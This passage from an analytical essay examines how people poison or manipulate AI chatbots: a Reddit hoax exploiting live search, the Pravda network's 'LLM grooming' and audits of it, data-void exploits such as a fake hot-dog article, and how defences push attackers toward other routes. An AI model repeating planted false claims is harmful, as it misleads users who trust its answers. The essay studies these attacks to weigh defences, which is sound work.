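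Writing such a post takes minutes and carries little risk. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). The hoax also worked much faster than poisoned training data could, because the search feature looks up pages when a user asks a question. For the same reason, DuckDuckGo could fix it quickly without training a new model. The hoax caused DuckDuckGo some embarrassment and repair work, and may have harmed users who believed the answer.

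Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies do much the same thing when they write web pages to influence chatbots' answers. A defence that made planting claims unprofitable might stop the companies but not the pranksters.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites based in Moscow. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, is reproduced in the AI Incident Database and quotes an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Yet The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. A publisher that depended on advertising would have given up. NewsGuard inferred that the articles were meant for chatbots instead of people, an interpretation that Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) publicized. The inference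 is reasonable, but a contractor paid by the article would also produce many articles that nobody read.

For its audit, published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, says the network aims to reach the models, which then repeat the claims to people in everyday answers. This tactic is called "LLM grooming".

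A smaller academic audit later that year got very different results. Chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and cited Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers blamed "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that searches turn up mainly propaganda. They thought adding reliable coverage of these subjects would help more than alarm about manipulation, but they called their audit preliminary and narrow. An article from UTS (2025), an Australian university, asks whether the fear of grooming is a moral panic, but treats Pravda as the best-documented example of grooming.

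Both audits could be right about the same chatbots, because the results depend on how many of the questions concern data voids. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim 60% of the time when the subject is a data void and 2% of the time otherwise (both figures are invented). It will repeat falsehoods in 31% of its answers if half the audit's questions concern data voids, but in only about 5% if one question in 20 does. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had already spread, so its result is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet such claims, though it may be a good guide to what happens when they ask about one.

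Some evidence suggests that the articles also reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's content in Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, along with signs that language models had been trained on it. This makes grooming more plausible, but it does not establish that the answers NewsGuard collected came from training rather than a live search.

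An attacker can deliberately exploit a data void, a subject about which little has been written, by finding one or creating one. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about how good he was at eating hot dogs, including a championship that did not exist. At $20 an hour, that attack cost about $7. Leading chatbots were repeating his claims within 24 hours. No other source contradicted him because nobody else had a reason to write about the subject.

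If data voids are the main cause, the number of articles matters less than what else is available on the subject. Suppose each of the 3.6 million articles cost a cent to produce (another invented figure). The network would have spent $36,000 in a year, a trivial sum for anyone with a government's backing. Most of that money would have gone on subjects where there was enough reliable reporting to outweigh the network's articles. Other people's journalism probably limited the network's influence more than its own budget did.

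Pravda's operators are best described as loss-indifferent towards AI developers. They gain when people believe their claims, whether or not OpenAI or Google loses anything. They would even lose by ruining a chatbot's reputation, because people wouldn't believe claims from a chatbot they didn't trust. But the operators do want the public to lose, because the public's loss is being misled.

| Campaign | Aim | Payoff type | Main limit on the attackers |
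|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Amusement at Microsoft's expense | Probably loss-seeking | Knowledge of the command, then access to the bot |
| Nightshade | Payment for artists or an end to scraping | Uses the loss as a threat | Artists' attention and computing power |
| Poison Fountain | Damage to AI models | Loss-seeking | Server capacity and developers' filters |
| r/poisonai | Embarrassing AI products | Mostly loss-seeking | Quick correction by the search engine |
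| Pravda | Spreading pro-Russian claims | Loss-indifferent towards developers | Reliable coverage of the same subjects |

Most of the campaigns in the table cost each participant so little that they barely show whether a higher cost would have deterred people. The table therefore does not establish that money never matters to attackers who aren't seeking profit.

### Attacks missing from the record

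We cannot work out how often attacks succeed from case reports. The same ten news stories about successful attacks could appear after ten attempts, if defences were useless, or after 10,000, if defences stopped nearly all of them.

The known cases also leave out successful attacks that nobody noticed. Members of r/poisonai want an audience, and anyone can check within seconds a false claim that the president has died. A false claim about a small company or an obscure medicine could survive for years. The record therefore contains too many pranks and too few attacks by people who wanted to stay hidden. It also seldom includes a usable figure for the defender's loss. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a griefing factor or use even a good estimate of Poison Fountain's budget to set a limit on the damage.

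To learn whether costs deter attackers who don't want money, we would have to count the people who considered an attack and decided it was too much trouble. Those people leave no trace, so it helps to look at a field where researchers have counted attacks before and after a defence made one kind of attack more difficult.

### Metal detectors and the next-best attack

In January 1973, American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. If ideologues ignored difficulty, terrorists would have kept trying to hijack planes and failed more often. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined what happened instead in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modeled the number of attacks of each type as depending on earlier attacks of every type, then tested whether the numbers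 shifted when a new policy began.

After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent, increased. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings declined, but assassinations of officials outside them rose.

Enders and Sandler explain this by treating a terrorist group much as economists treat a household on a fixed income. The group has limited money, people and time, and it chooses the mix of attacks that best serves its cause. When hijackings become more difficult, they use more of these resources compared with other attacks, so the group carries out fewer of them. This explanation does not assume that attacks are profitable.

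Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has $100,000 a year and wants publicity. A hijacking costs $20,000 and earns 10 points of publicity, while a kidnapping costs $25,000 and earns 8. The group does best with five hijackings, which earn 50 points. If metal detectors double the cost of a hijacking to $40,000, the group does best with four kidnappings, which earn 32 points. Hijackings stop, but the group's publicity falls by only 36%. Doubling the cost of hijackings again would not reduce it further, because the group has already stopped using them.

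The counts combine many groups, so they cannot prove that the people who gave up hijacking were the ones who took up kidnapping. Enders and Sandler also did not observe anyone's budget. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if attackers don't care what an attack costs.

A hobbyist who poisons AI systems is limited mostly by spare time. Someone willing to spend 20 hours a year can make 60 attempts if each takes 20 minutes, but only ten if each takes two hours. This person makes fewer attempts when each takes longer, but doesn't stop because attacks have become unprofitable. Defences that make attacks more time-consuming therefore still reduce the damage from such people, as long as they have no quicker method to turn to.

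Attackers often have easier ways to misuse AI systems. Someone refused by one model can try a weaker one, and people who want to plant false claims have several routes. Even if a developer cleans its training data perfectly, the rabies hoax still works, because the search feature reads live web pages. If the developer removes the Pravda sites from its search results, the operators can place the same stories elsewhere. Lawfare describes how another Russian operation, Storm-1516, passes its stories through many layers of other outlets until they reach search results. If the Pravda operators did this, the developer would face the same claims from sources that are harder to recognise.

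Safeguards against one kind of harm can similarly lead attackers to switch to another. Developers defend most heavily against biological misuse, so an attacker who wants to frighten people by any means may turn to hacking instead. That can still be a good outcome if a hacking attack would do much less harm than a biological one. But a developer who counts only the biological requests it has blocked will overestimate how much harm it has prevented, just as an airport would if it counted only hijackings.

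Whether switching attacks can increase the damage depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to cause losses and knows the options has already chosen the most damaging combination the budget allows. Making any attack more expensive leaves fewer combinations within the budget, so the damage can fall or stay the same but cannot rise. An attacker with another aim has no reason to choose attacks by the damage they do, so switching can increase it. If each hijacking in the example costs the victims $1 million and each kidnapping costs them $3 million, the detectors raise the total loss from $5 million to $12 million, even though the group gets less of the publicity it wanted.

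Cutting the attackers' resources avoids this problem in Enders and Sandler's model, because a poorer group can afford less of everything. If the budget in the example were halved to $50,000, the group could afford only two hijackings, regardless of its preferences. An AI company can do something similar by working with other companies to ban an attacker from all their services. That would not work against someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.
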